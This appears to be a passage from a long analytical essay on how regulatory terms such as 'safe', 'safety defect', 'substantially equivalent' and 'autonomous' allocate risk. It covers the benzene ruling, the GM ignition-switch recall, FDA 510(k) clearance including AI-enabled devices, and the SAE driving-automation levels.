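### Who bears the uncertainty

Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, did not claim that "safe" meant risk-free either, but he objected to requiring OSHA to find a significant risk when nobody could measure it. Few American workplaces had kept benzene below 10 ppm for long, and the disease was slow to develop, so direct evidence about levels between 1 and 10 ppm would not exist for years. If OSHA had to wait for that evidence, Marshall wrote, American workers would carry the whole "burden of medical uncertainty". Otherwise, OSHA would have to produce a figure from arbitrary assumptions and, in effect,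 deceive the public about how much it knew. Marshall also thought OSHA had already found a significant risk "in the sense that the word is normally used", because many experts had testified that levels above 1 ppm were dangerous.

The plurality replied that OSHA had not really tried to estimate the risk, since its policy treated any risk as enough to justify a limit. It added that the agency could set a limit on imperfect evidence and use medical tests to check whether the limit was low enough. Marshall wrote that facts alone cannot settle whether a risk is tolerable, and Stevens agreed that the choice of a "significant" level would rest largely on policy.

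Stevens was right that "safe" cannot sensibly mean free of all risk, but that did not settle who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Congress could have used his definition and still required industry to prove that 10 ppm of benzene was safe. It had done something similar for pesticides, whose makers had to show that their products remained safe. Because the 1970 Act had no such clause, Stevens inferred that Congress wanted the usual rule, under which the agency must prove its case. That reading is reasonable, but it left workers exposed to up to 10 ppm while OSHA gathered its proof.

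OSHA built its procedures around the plurality's approach, although Marshall had been confident that later judges would abandon it. Companies learned to argue about the word "significant". The Center for Public Integrity's *Campaign to weaken worker protections* (2015) describes a later dispute over chromium, in which companies argued that there was no significant risk even though as many as one worker in three would probably have developed cancer after a career of exposure at the legal limit.

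### The cost of the delay

OSHA issued the 1 ppm limit again in September 1987, this time with a numerical risk assessment. It took effect on 10 December 1987, according to OSHA's *Benzene* (1987), nearly ten years after the rule the judges had rejected.

In an analysis published in 1988, Infante and DiStasio applied OSHA's final risk assessment to the extra benzene that American workers had breathed over ten years. They predicted 198 additional deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another cancer. Nicholson and Landrigan's *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* (1989) covered exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987. It combined figures for 238,000 exposed people in seven occupational groups with the relationship between dose and disease in three earlier studies, and estimated between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths.

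Both are forecasts, not counts of deaths, and Infante had a long personal involvement in the dispute. In 1978 OSHA had said it was impossible to quantify the benefits of its rule precisely. The later estimates lend some support to Stevens, because they show that researchers could make a rough calculation once they had more data. But the highest figure in the second estimate is 16 times the lowest, and a range that wide would hardly have ended the argument, as Marshall predicted. The ruling was not the only cause of the delay, since OSHA took another seven years to issue a new rule. Infante blames much of the slowness in setting standards since then on the elaborate risk analyses that followed the ruling.

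The new limit did not make workplaces safe in the plurality's sense. OSHA estimated that a working life at 1 ppm would still cause 10 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, ten times the level it calls significant. It stopped at 1 ppm because it did not think a lower limit was feasible for industry. A finding of significant risk allows OSHA to act, but feasibility determines how strict the limit can be. An employer can therefore obey the law while exposing workers to a risk that OSHA considers significant.

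That estimate may be too high. A 1994 analysis, which counted only certain types of leukaemia, put the figure between 0.02 and 5.1 per 1,000, although Infante thinks its data were biased. Most American workplaces were also keeping exposure to 0.2 to 0.3 ppm or less by the time he wrote. But the US National Cancer Institute's NCI Cancer Bulletin reports that a 2004 study found blood damage in workers exposed to less than 1 ppm.

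"In a given context" can also mean in a given country. A 2019 Chinese standard allowed 6 milligrams of benzene per cubic metre of workplace air, against about 3.25 in the United States, according to *The characteristics of chronic benzene poisoning in 176 Chinese occupational population cases*. Air with a benzene level between those limits would have been legal in China but not in the United States.

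### Who decides what is tolerable

Defenders of tolerable risk first point out that nobody can eliminate all risk. Benzene occurs naturally, and city air contains some. Chief Justice Burger, who joined Stevens' opinion, wrote that "perfect safety is a chimera". Government scientists had by then listed 2,415 substances that might cause cancer at work, and reducing every one to the lowest feasible level could have been enormously expensive.

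Justice Powell added that ignoring costs could leave people less safe overall, because money spent on a small risk is not available for a larger one. By OSHA's own figures, the benzene rule would have cost about $82,000 for each worker it protected in benzene production, but only $1,390 in most rubber manufacturing, so the money for one worker in the first industry could have protected 59 in the second. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* makes a similar case for comparing costs and benefits when resources are limited. Marshall pointed out, however, that most of the benzene rule's cost was a one-off expense that would also protect future workers. An oil company that saves $82,000 also does not have to spend it on protecting rubber workers.

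The main objection is that the people who decide what risk is tolerable are seldom the people who bear it. Workers, rather than judges or oil executives, faced breathing 10 ppm of benzene for 45 years. They had some say in the limit but could not set it. Several testified at OSHA's hearings, a trade union body was the lead party defending the rule, and some unions wanted a stricter limit than OSHA's.

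Britain has at least made the decision in public. Its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other industries. HSE circulated a draft of the wider version in 1999 and received over 150 responses, most of them favourable. The final version, *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable", which Guide 51 treats as synonyms. For HSE, a tolerable risk is one that society as a whole will live with for some benefit, provided someone is properly controlling it, though individuals may still object to having it imposed on them.

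For the risk of death, HSE puts the upper limit of the tolerable region at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. These figures are annual, whereas OSHA's covers a whole working life. A worker who faced HSE's maximum for 45 years would have about a 44 in 1,000 chance of dying from it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that a risk between these limits is tolerable only if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

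HSE's limits therefore allow workers ten times the risk they allow the public. Arguments for the difference are that workers receive wages and training and can in principle leave, though the last may not convince a worker with few other job offers. Because HSE published both numbers, anyone can see the gap and challenge it, which is much harder when a committee or company simply calls something safe.

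## "Safety defect": the General Motors ignition switch

An American carmaker must recall a car if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is "related to motor ...". It has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and must notify owners and provide a remedy. If the defect is only a nuisance, the company can leave it alone or send dealers a bulletin. The company is usually the first to decide whether a defect is related to safety, because it holds most of the complaints and test results.

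Congress defined "motor vehicle safety" in two parts: a car must not expose people to an "unreasonable risk of accidents", and if an accident happens, it must not leave them in undue danger of death or injury. A car that stalls in traffic might fail the first part, and a car whose airbags do not work might fail the second. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with General Motors (GM), a company that failed to report a safety defect on time owed up to $7,000 per car, with a maximum of $35 million for a related series of violations. At $7,000 per car, a company would reach that maximum with 5,000 cars. Congress set no criminal penalty for failing to report.

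### How a stall became an inconvenience

In 2001 GM told the supplier of a new ignition switch that turning the key out of "Run" must take at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque. Early versions repeatedly failed that test. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004, both small cars that it marketed as affordable and safe. It later admitted all this in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

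A driver's knee could knock the key out of position, shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and airbags. Customers began to complain almost immediately, and in November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries. The engineers decided that the switch was not a safety concern. Managers believed that a driver could coast a stalled car safely off the road, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of testimony reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. Most of the engineers did not realise that the airbags would also fail.

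GM staff treated the switch as a "customer convenience" issue, "something annoying but not particularly problematic", according to the investigation GM later commissioned (quoted in GM Authority, 2014). So when no proposed fix represented "an acceptable business case", GM closed the first inquiry in March 2005. It also rejected a change to the head of the key that would have prevented many of the shutoffs for less than a dollar a car. One manager disagreed, arguing that the sudden loss of power steering and brakes might be a safety problem and that GM should therefore fix it whatever the cost.

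The label also kept the matter out of GM's recall process. In the summer of 2005, the group that investigated cars already on the road took the switch to the first meeting in that process, where the participants decided it was not a safety concern and went no further. GM told the press the same thing, and a writer for the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* made fun of the company for pretending that "turning off the engine by mistake isn't a safety issue". The writer used "safety" in its ordinary sense, which was closer to the statute than GM's was.

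GM had warned dealers about a possible "stall" in February 2005. Anton Valukas, the outside lawyer whom GM asked to find out why the recall had taken so long, notes in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that this warning did not go to consumers. A more formal bulletin later that year left out the word "stall". The senior manager responsible knew that customers would use the word, but wanted to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reported that Valukas called "stall" a "hot" word at GM because it suggested that the company should recall the car. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin, which offered a small plastic insert to narrow the slot in the key. Only about 430 customers received one in nine years.

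GM had an argument for its position. Its staff had told NHTSA that a defect that causes stalling is not necessarily a safety defect, and NHTSA agreed. But that didn't settle whether this particular stall was dangerous, and GM's engineers decided that question without knowing how the stall affected the airbags.

### From the first deaths to the recall

In July 2004 a mother of three died in an Ion whose airbags did not inflate. A 16-year-old driver died in a Cobalt in Maryland a year later, and the car's data recorder showed the key in the "Accessory" position. After two teenagers died in Wisconsin in October 2006, a police officer examined their Cobalt and wrote that the position of the switch had prevented the airbags from deploying. GM's investigators took several more years to reach that conclusion.

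One reason was that in April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger version for new cars but kept the same part number, so nobody could tell the two apart without dismantling them. By early 2011, GM lawyers handling claims over airbag failures knew that several cases involved some "anomaly" in the ignition switch. By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags and that people had died. GM announced the first recall in February 2014.

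### Words to avoid

The consent order included slides from a GM training session for engineers in January 2008. One slide listed "judgment words" that they should keep out of reports and presentations. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". "Corvair-like" was also on the list, after the car in which Erling Larsen was injured. But so were "dangerous", "defect", "problem", "safety" and "serious", and the next slide suggested replacements:

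| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Defect, defective | Does not perform to design |

The slides gave two reasons. The first was accuracy, which meant that engineers should report facts and leave out speculation and emotional language. The second was that outsiders might read the documents and take words out of context. The slides showed newspaper headlines about recalls and quoted a memo that lawyers had used in a trial against DaimlerChrysler.

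Some of this was good advice. A report that windscreen wipers run for a few seconds and then stop for several minutes is more useful to engineers than "unbelievable engineering screw up", which the slides listed as an unhelpful comment. "Visible crack 25mm long" is likewise better than "failed". But a recall committee can't learn from a measurement alone whether anyone could get hurt, and the slides also listed "This is a safety and security issue" as unhelpful. The recall duty depends on the words "defect" and "safety", so an engineer who followed the guidance could describe a dangerous part in detail without ever raising the legal question. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to call an event "misalignment" or a "security incident".

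NHTSA (2014) criticised GM for discouraging words that engineers needed, and the consent order required GM to "expressly disavow" that guidance in new training. The slides came too late to explain the original mistake, because GM had classified the stall as an inconvenience more than two years earlier. They are better evidence of a habit that made the mistake harder to correct.

### Who paid, and who could claim

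GM recalled 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States under the consent order. Fortune (2016) puts the total recall at 2.6 million. The company admitted failing to report the defect on time and paid the maximum penalty of $35 million, or about $16 for each vehicle recalled in the United States. Without that cap, the penalty could have reached $15.3 billion.

The other payments were much larger:

| Payment | Amount |
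|---|---|
| Compensation fund for deaths and injuries | $594.5 million |
| Forfeiture to the US government, 2015 | $900 million |
| Settlement of most of the civil lawsuits, 2015 | $575 million |

The forfeiture was part of an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years. Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA. They also charged it with wire fraud, because it had kept assuring used-car buyers that the ignition systems met its safety standards. They had charged no employees when they announced the deal, which drew criticism (Juneau Empire, *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal*). By the end of 2015 GM had spent over $2 billion on the affair, according to Autoblog (2015). Internal slides that the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) published had estimated the cost of replacing the switches at $37.7 million.

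General Motors' bankruptcy in 2009 created another obstacle for many of the people harmed. In July of that year, a new company bought the old GM's main business under a court order. The International Business Times reported that the new GM maintained it was not liable for damages over defects from before the reorganisation. In April 2009, a Cobalt crash in Pennsylvania had killed a grandmother and her 13-year-old granddaughter and paralysed a one-year-old boy. In GM's view, any claim over that crash had to be made against the old company, which was being wound up. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let GM use the sale to block ignition-switch claims, because the old company had never told these customers about the defect.

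By then the compensation fund had finished its work. GM had set it up to handle claims from customers, many of whom had bought their cars before the bankruptcy, according to Insurance Journal (2015). Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran it, received 4,343 claims and accepted 399, for 124 deaths and 275 injuries (Los Angeles Times, *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million*, 2015). Feinberg's deputy said the rejected claimants could not show any connection to the switch.

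GM had first counted 13 deaths and later acknowledged 15. Part of the difference between GM's count and the fund's came from the rules for counting. The fund required no technical evaluation and ignored any negligence by the driver, although 61% of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as drinking or not wearing a seat belt. GM counted only deaths in crashes where the switch might have stopped the front airbags from inflating. That description leaves out a woman who died in Georgia in March 2010, because her family blamed the loss of power steering and nobody alleged that the airbag should have inflated.

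### Whether the label caused the delay

The best evidence that the label mattered comes from another Cobalt recall. Nine days before the Georgia crash, GM recalled the car for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was in itself a safety defect. The faulty ignition switch also cut off the power steering, along with much else, but GM did not recall cars for the switch until four years later. The 2008 training slides contain a similar contrast. GM planned to spend $8.9 million, about $73 a car, on extra ceiling padding for 122,000 Cobalts that might not meet a federal standard, though it had refused to spend a dollar a car on the key.

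Anton Valukas told the Senate that engineers argued about cost because they did not understand that they were dealing with a safety defect (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes his report's stronger conclusion that cost would have been "immaterial" if they had classified the problem correctly. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, stressed that Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost (DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*). That may be true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because engineers who had called the stall an inconvenience could reject a fix on cost without thinking that they were trading away anyone's safety.

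Critics doubt that the label was an honest mistake. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling had led to over 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case on whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect. These critics think GM knew what "safety defect" covered and avoided the term because recalls are expensive. The deliberate removal of "stall" from the bulletin supports them, at least about one senior manager. But the engineers seem not to have known about the airbags, and the label would have been much harder to defend if they had.

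The unchanged part number is the main rival explanation for the middle years. Because the switch was supposedly the same, investigators wondered why crash data looked so different for cars built after the change. The engineer also told them he had never changed the switch. They learned of the change only in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart. Fortune (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that the decision to keep the part number prevented investigators from learning what had happened "for years". But other engineers knew about the change, and one inquiry had recorded it in March 2007.

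Valukas also blamed GM's confusing committees and a widespread feeling that someone else was responsible. The regulator, NHTSA, looked at airbag failures in Cobalts in 2007 and 2010, and decided each time that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. But the department's own auditors found that NHTSA had received data on the switch as early as 2003, some of it inconsistently categorised (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015).

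The label therefore best explains the early years, when a fix would have done the most good. If GM had acted in March 2005, it could have kept the faulty switch out of many cars it had not yet built. All but two of the fatal crashes that prosecutors described happened after that date.

The definition of "safety defect" cannot explain the last part of the delay, because some GM staff knew from the spring of 2012 that they had one. The law gave the company five working days to report it. Staff instead kept the matter "offline", outside the normal recall process, while they prepared answers for NHTSA, the press and customers. GM took about 20 months to announce the recall, and the last of the 15 deaths it acknowledged happened during that time.

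## "Substantially equivalent": medical devices cleared by comparison with older ones

General Motors decided for itself whether its ignition switch was a safety problem. The maker of a pacemaker or an artificial hip must instead go to a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before selling the device in the United States. But the FDA usually asks only whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, and the older one may have reached patients without anyone showing that it was safe.

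### Two routes to market

In 1976 Congress first gave the FDA the power to review medical devices before they went on sale, after several had injured people. The most notorious was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb that about 2.2 million American women used in the early 1970s. Its promoters called it safe and effective. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), cited a congressional report that linked it to 16 deaths by mid-1975.

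The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III. Congress meant new Class III devices to go through premarket approval, in which the maker must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The maker submits its studies, design, manufacturing methods and label, and the FDA weighs the probable benefit against the probable harm. "Safe" again means that the risk is tolerable, so the FDA could allow a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of those who used it survived.

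The other route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. Congress let devices already on sale stay on the market because it could not pull them all while the FDA reviewed them. Since this alone would have shielded their makers from competition, Congress also let a new device skip premarket approval if it was substantially equivalent to an old one. For high-risk devices, this exception was supposed to last only until the FDA had reviewed each old type, but the FDA fell far behind.

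| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market |
| Average FDA review time (1987 figures) | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
| Devices the FDA let onto the market in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |

The review times appear in the Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), which also notes that 80% of new Class III devices were still reaching the market without premarket approval in 1990.

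### How the comparisons form a chain

Congress defined "substantially equivalent" in 1990. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one, which regulators call the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics. If its materials, design or energy source differ significantly, the maker must instead show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The FDA may ask for clinical data, but laboratory tests are often enough.

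The same law let companies cite predicates that had been cleared through 510(k). Suppose a company was selling hip implant A in 1970, and nobody had tested it in a trial. The FDA clears implant B in 1985 because it is equivalent to A, C in 1995 because it is equivalent to B, and D in 2005 because it is equivalent to C. Each time, the FDA compares the new implant with the previous one, so none of the clearances establishes how safe A was.

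The chain is still valid even if A's maker stopped selling it in 1980 because it kept failing. A company may cite a withdrawn device unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. The head of the FDA's device centre, Jeffrey Shuren, said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept such predicates, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

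Small differences can also add up. If each device were 3% more likely to fail than its predicate, nobody would notice at any one step, but after 20 steps the newest device would be about 80% more likely to fail than the first. Critics call this gradual drift "predicate creep". In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) traced the da Vinci Si surgical robot through a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories. The robot's ancestors include forceps and tissue-freezing probes.

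Public records often don't show what evidence a chain of clearances is based on. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, six had no summary in the FDA's database, and the summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results and no clinical data.

### The ASR hip

The Articular Surface Replacement, or ASR, was an artificial hip in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced it in 2003. The FDA cleared a version called the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study, although metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices.

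Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA documents to trace the ASR XL back through 95 devices and more than five decades. They found that the clearance relied on a "split predicate", meaning that the hip's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The chain ended at three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. These had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients so often needed a second operation (a revision).

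Registries that track hip replacements found the problem. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007 and for the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the American clearance. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide in August 2010.

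By then about 93,000 people had received some type of ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. If the 13% rate held for all of them, roughly 12,000 would have needed another operation within five years, compared with about 3,000 with an average hip implant. Wear between the metal surfaces released particles of cobalt and chromium, which could inflame the tissue around the joint, and some hips were failing before the patient felt any pain.

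Ardaugh and colleagues proposed a clinical trial as the remedy, since the high revision rate was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. A trial would probably have helped, but most trials follow far fewer patients than registries do, and a small one could have missed the high rate.

In November 2013 DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle with roughly 8,000 American patients who had already had revision surgery, an average of a little over $300,000 each before legal fees. Those patients could bring claims partly because the FDA had never determined that the hip was safe.

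### Why approval protects the maker and clearance does not

The 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. This is called preemption, meaning that US federal law overrides state law. Most injury lawsuits are brought under state law, so patients' right to compensation depends on whether the FDA's decision about a device counts as a federal requirement.

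Lora Lohr had a Medtronic pacemaker. In 1982, the FDA had cleared its lead, the part that carries the signal to the heart, as equivalent to leads on sale before 1976. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and Lohr needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the lead had probably caused the failure. When she sued, Medtronic argued that federal law preempted her claims.

The justices let her sue. Justice Stevens quoted the appeals court's view that 510(k) review is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had not required the lead to take any particular form, so a Florida jury that found the design careless would not contradict the agency. In its letter to Medtronic, the FDA had warned that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval", and that suggesting otherwise would be misbranding.

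Charles Riegel's case involved a Medtronic balloon catheter that had gone through the harder route, premarket approval, which the FDA granted in 1994. In 1996 the catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen one of Riegel's coronary arteries, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that premarket approval did impose federal requirements, because the maker had to build the device almost exactly as the FDA had approved it. Those requirements preempted state-law claims that the approved design or label was unsafe, so his case never reached a jury. He might have lost there anyway, because the label warned against use in arteries like his and the doctor had inflated the balloon beyond its rated pressure.

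A patient injured by a badly designed device can therefore sue the maker if the FDA found only that the device resembled an older one, but usually cannot if the FDA found it safe and effective. The main exception is a "parallel" claim, that the maker broke the FDA's rules. The Riegels raised that argument too late. Without such a claim, the patient and any health insurer bear the loss, unless someone else, such as the doctor, was at fault. The FDA can order a recall or a refund, but the 1976 law gives injured patients no federal right to damages.

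Justice Scalia defended this result by arguing that the FDA weighs the patients a device will help against those it will harm, whereas a jury sees only the person the device harmed. He reasoned that if juries in 50 states could each demand a safer but less effective catheter, other patients might lose a device they needed. Ginsburg replied that Congress had passed the law to protect patients from devices like the Dalkon Shield, and had given no sign of wanting to take away their right to sue. Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because he thought the word "requirement" covered the duties that juries enforce.

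Scalia's argument is strongest if the FDA has good evidence when it approves a device, but it often has less evidence than "reasonable assurance" suggests. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) cites a study which found that only 27% of the trials behind approved heart devices were randomised. Ginsburg quoted a former FDA chief counsel who thought that even thorough review could miss dangers that appear only after years of use. Lawsuits could have compensated patients harmed in this way.

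Some defence lawyers want to extend the protection to cleared devices. vLex's *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* argues that the 1996 ruling concerned a temporary process in which a company only had to file a notice, whereas the FDA now decides whether the device can be sold. The argument has some force because the modern definition mentions safety. But that definition still measures safety against the predicate, and the justices repeated the contrast between the two routes in *Riegel*.

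### The dispute over the 510(k) route

In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which the FDA had asked to review the 510(k) process, recommended replacing it. The committee's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. When the FDA first sorted the pre-1976 devices into classes, its advisers had considered types of device, not whether individual products worked. The committee's chairman, David Challoner, described the result to Scientific American as a "daisy chain" of devices going back to 1976 (*Common Medical Devices Not Adequately Tested for Safety or Efficacy, Report Says*).

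The committee did not think there was a public-health crisis, because years of use had given at least some confidence in the older devices. Shuren said the FDA should keep the process and improve it, and that American devices had "a strong track record of safety and effectiveness". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, called the process "overwhelmingly safe" and objected to replacing it with something untried. The committee had offered no detailed replacement. But it had found that the available information on devices in use was too poor to judge their safety, which weakens the basis for its own reassurance and for the FDA's and AdvaMed's claims.

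Recall counts, which critics have often relied on, prove little about 510(k) because nearly all the devices that the FDA reviews come through it. Of 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered most serious, 80 (71%) involved 510(k) devices, according to a study summarised in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*.

Dubin and colleagues avoided this mistake by following 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017:

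| Estimated chance of recall within nine years | Approved devices | 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
| Any recall | 32.0% | 12.6% |
| Most serious kind of recall | 5.8% | 0.9% |

These figures undermine the claim that 510(k) devices are more likely to fail than approved ones. They also make *Riegel* harder to defend, because the patients with the least power to sue have the devices most prone to recall. The figures don't show that approval makes devices more dangerous, since approved devices are riskier to begin with and the FDA watches them more closely.

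Comparing 510(k) devices with one another is a better test of the chain itself. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious kind of recall were 6.4 times as likely to undergo one as matched devices without such predicates. Eric Henry, who advises device companies at a law firm, replied in Schmitt's *Expert* (2023) that a company may have fixed the predicate's fault, and a later change may have caused the new one. He also pointed out that the FDA counts many corrections as "recalls" even if the product stays on the market, but that matters less here because the study counted only the most serious recalls. A recalled predicate looks like a good reason to ask for more evidence, though the result does not prove that faults pass from one device to the next, because some kinds of device may be harder to make safely.

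### AI-enabled devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most help radiologists read scans. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none used generative AI. That title uses "approved" in its ordinary sense, but the FDA would not let most of these makers call their devices approved. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of the list through 2025, in which 1,376 of 1,430 devices (96%) had come through 510(k). Under *Lohr*, patients harmed by the design of one of those 1,376 devices should at least be able to sue.

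*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices by November 2024, most often over diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. The 6.3% recall rate is lower than the 11.4% that *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives for a much larger group of 510(k) devices, but many of the AI devices were new and had had less time to fail.

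*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalls among 903 devices. Companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. Much of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as whether the software came with its own hardware. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. The evidence that testing prevents recalls of AI devices is therefore suggestive at best.

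Recalls would also miss software that reads scans exactly as its maker intended but improves nobody's health, because the company would have no reason to recall it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that 510(k) lets gaps in evidence pass from one AI device to the next, so doctors may rely on a tool without knowing whether it helps patients.

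## "Autonomous": driving automation levels and Tesla's Autopilot

The FDA does not let the makers of most AI medical devices call them "approved". Tesla, by contrast, used the name "Autopilot" for more than eleven years before a California regulator made it drop the word from its advertising there. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. Engineers class it as driver assistance, as Tesla did when dealing with regulators, but many drivers took the name to mean that the system could do more.

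### Who watches the road and who takes over

The engineers' categories come from SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts, which first issued its standard J3016 in 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition that a committee drafted jointly with ISO, has six levels:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot cope |
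|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, with the system doing one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in defined conditions | System | A person, after an alert or an obvious fault |
| 4 | System, in defined conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever people can drive | System | System |

The largest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car can steer and brake for an hour without help, but the person behind the wheel is still driving, because noticing hazards is part of driving. At Level 3, that person may look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, so it never needs a person to take over, though it may work only in one city or on certain roads.

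The manufacturer assigns a system's level according to what it designed the system to do, because, SAE explains, no set of tests could conclusively identify the level. The levels do not rank quality. The human's role likewise depends on what the person is expected to do, not on what they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control "still has the role of driver", and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. This is sensible up to a point, since drivers should not be able to end a duty by neglecting it, but it means the company selling the system decides, in effect, who was supposed to be watching.

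SAE advises against the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving", either because they are imprecise and therefore misleading or because people often apply them to Levels 1 and 2. Robotics researchers had used "autonomous" for systems that can make their own decisions. As the word spread, some people reserved it for Level 5 and others used it for every level. SAE adds that even the most advanced systems obey their users' commands, so they do not govern themselves. "Self-driving" can mean that a car has no driver at all, or only that the system does part of the driving.

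Engineers had discouraged the word "autonomous" in J3016 "right from day one", according to SAE's own magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022). SAE's preferred terms are not much easier for outsiders, and few car buyers would notice the difference between two of them. A "driving automation system" can be anything from Level 1 to Level 5, but an "Automated Driving System", with capital letters, must be Level 3 or above.

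The 2021 edition called Level 2 "Partial Driving Automation" and Level 5 "Full Driving Automation". The Level 5 label is uncomfortably close to "Full Self-Driving Capability", Tesla's name for a more advanced package that was also Level 2. SAE International's September 2026 revision has plainer labels. Level 2 is now "driver support" for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary".

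### Two descriptions of one product

J3016 imposes no requirements, but lawmakers needed a way to say which cars their rules covered. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles. SAE noted that some states had defined "autonomous", a word it rejects, as roughly Level 3 and above.

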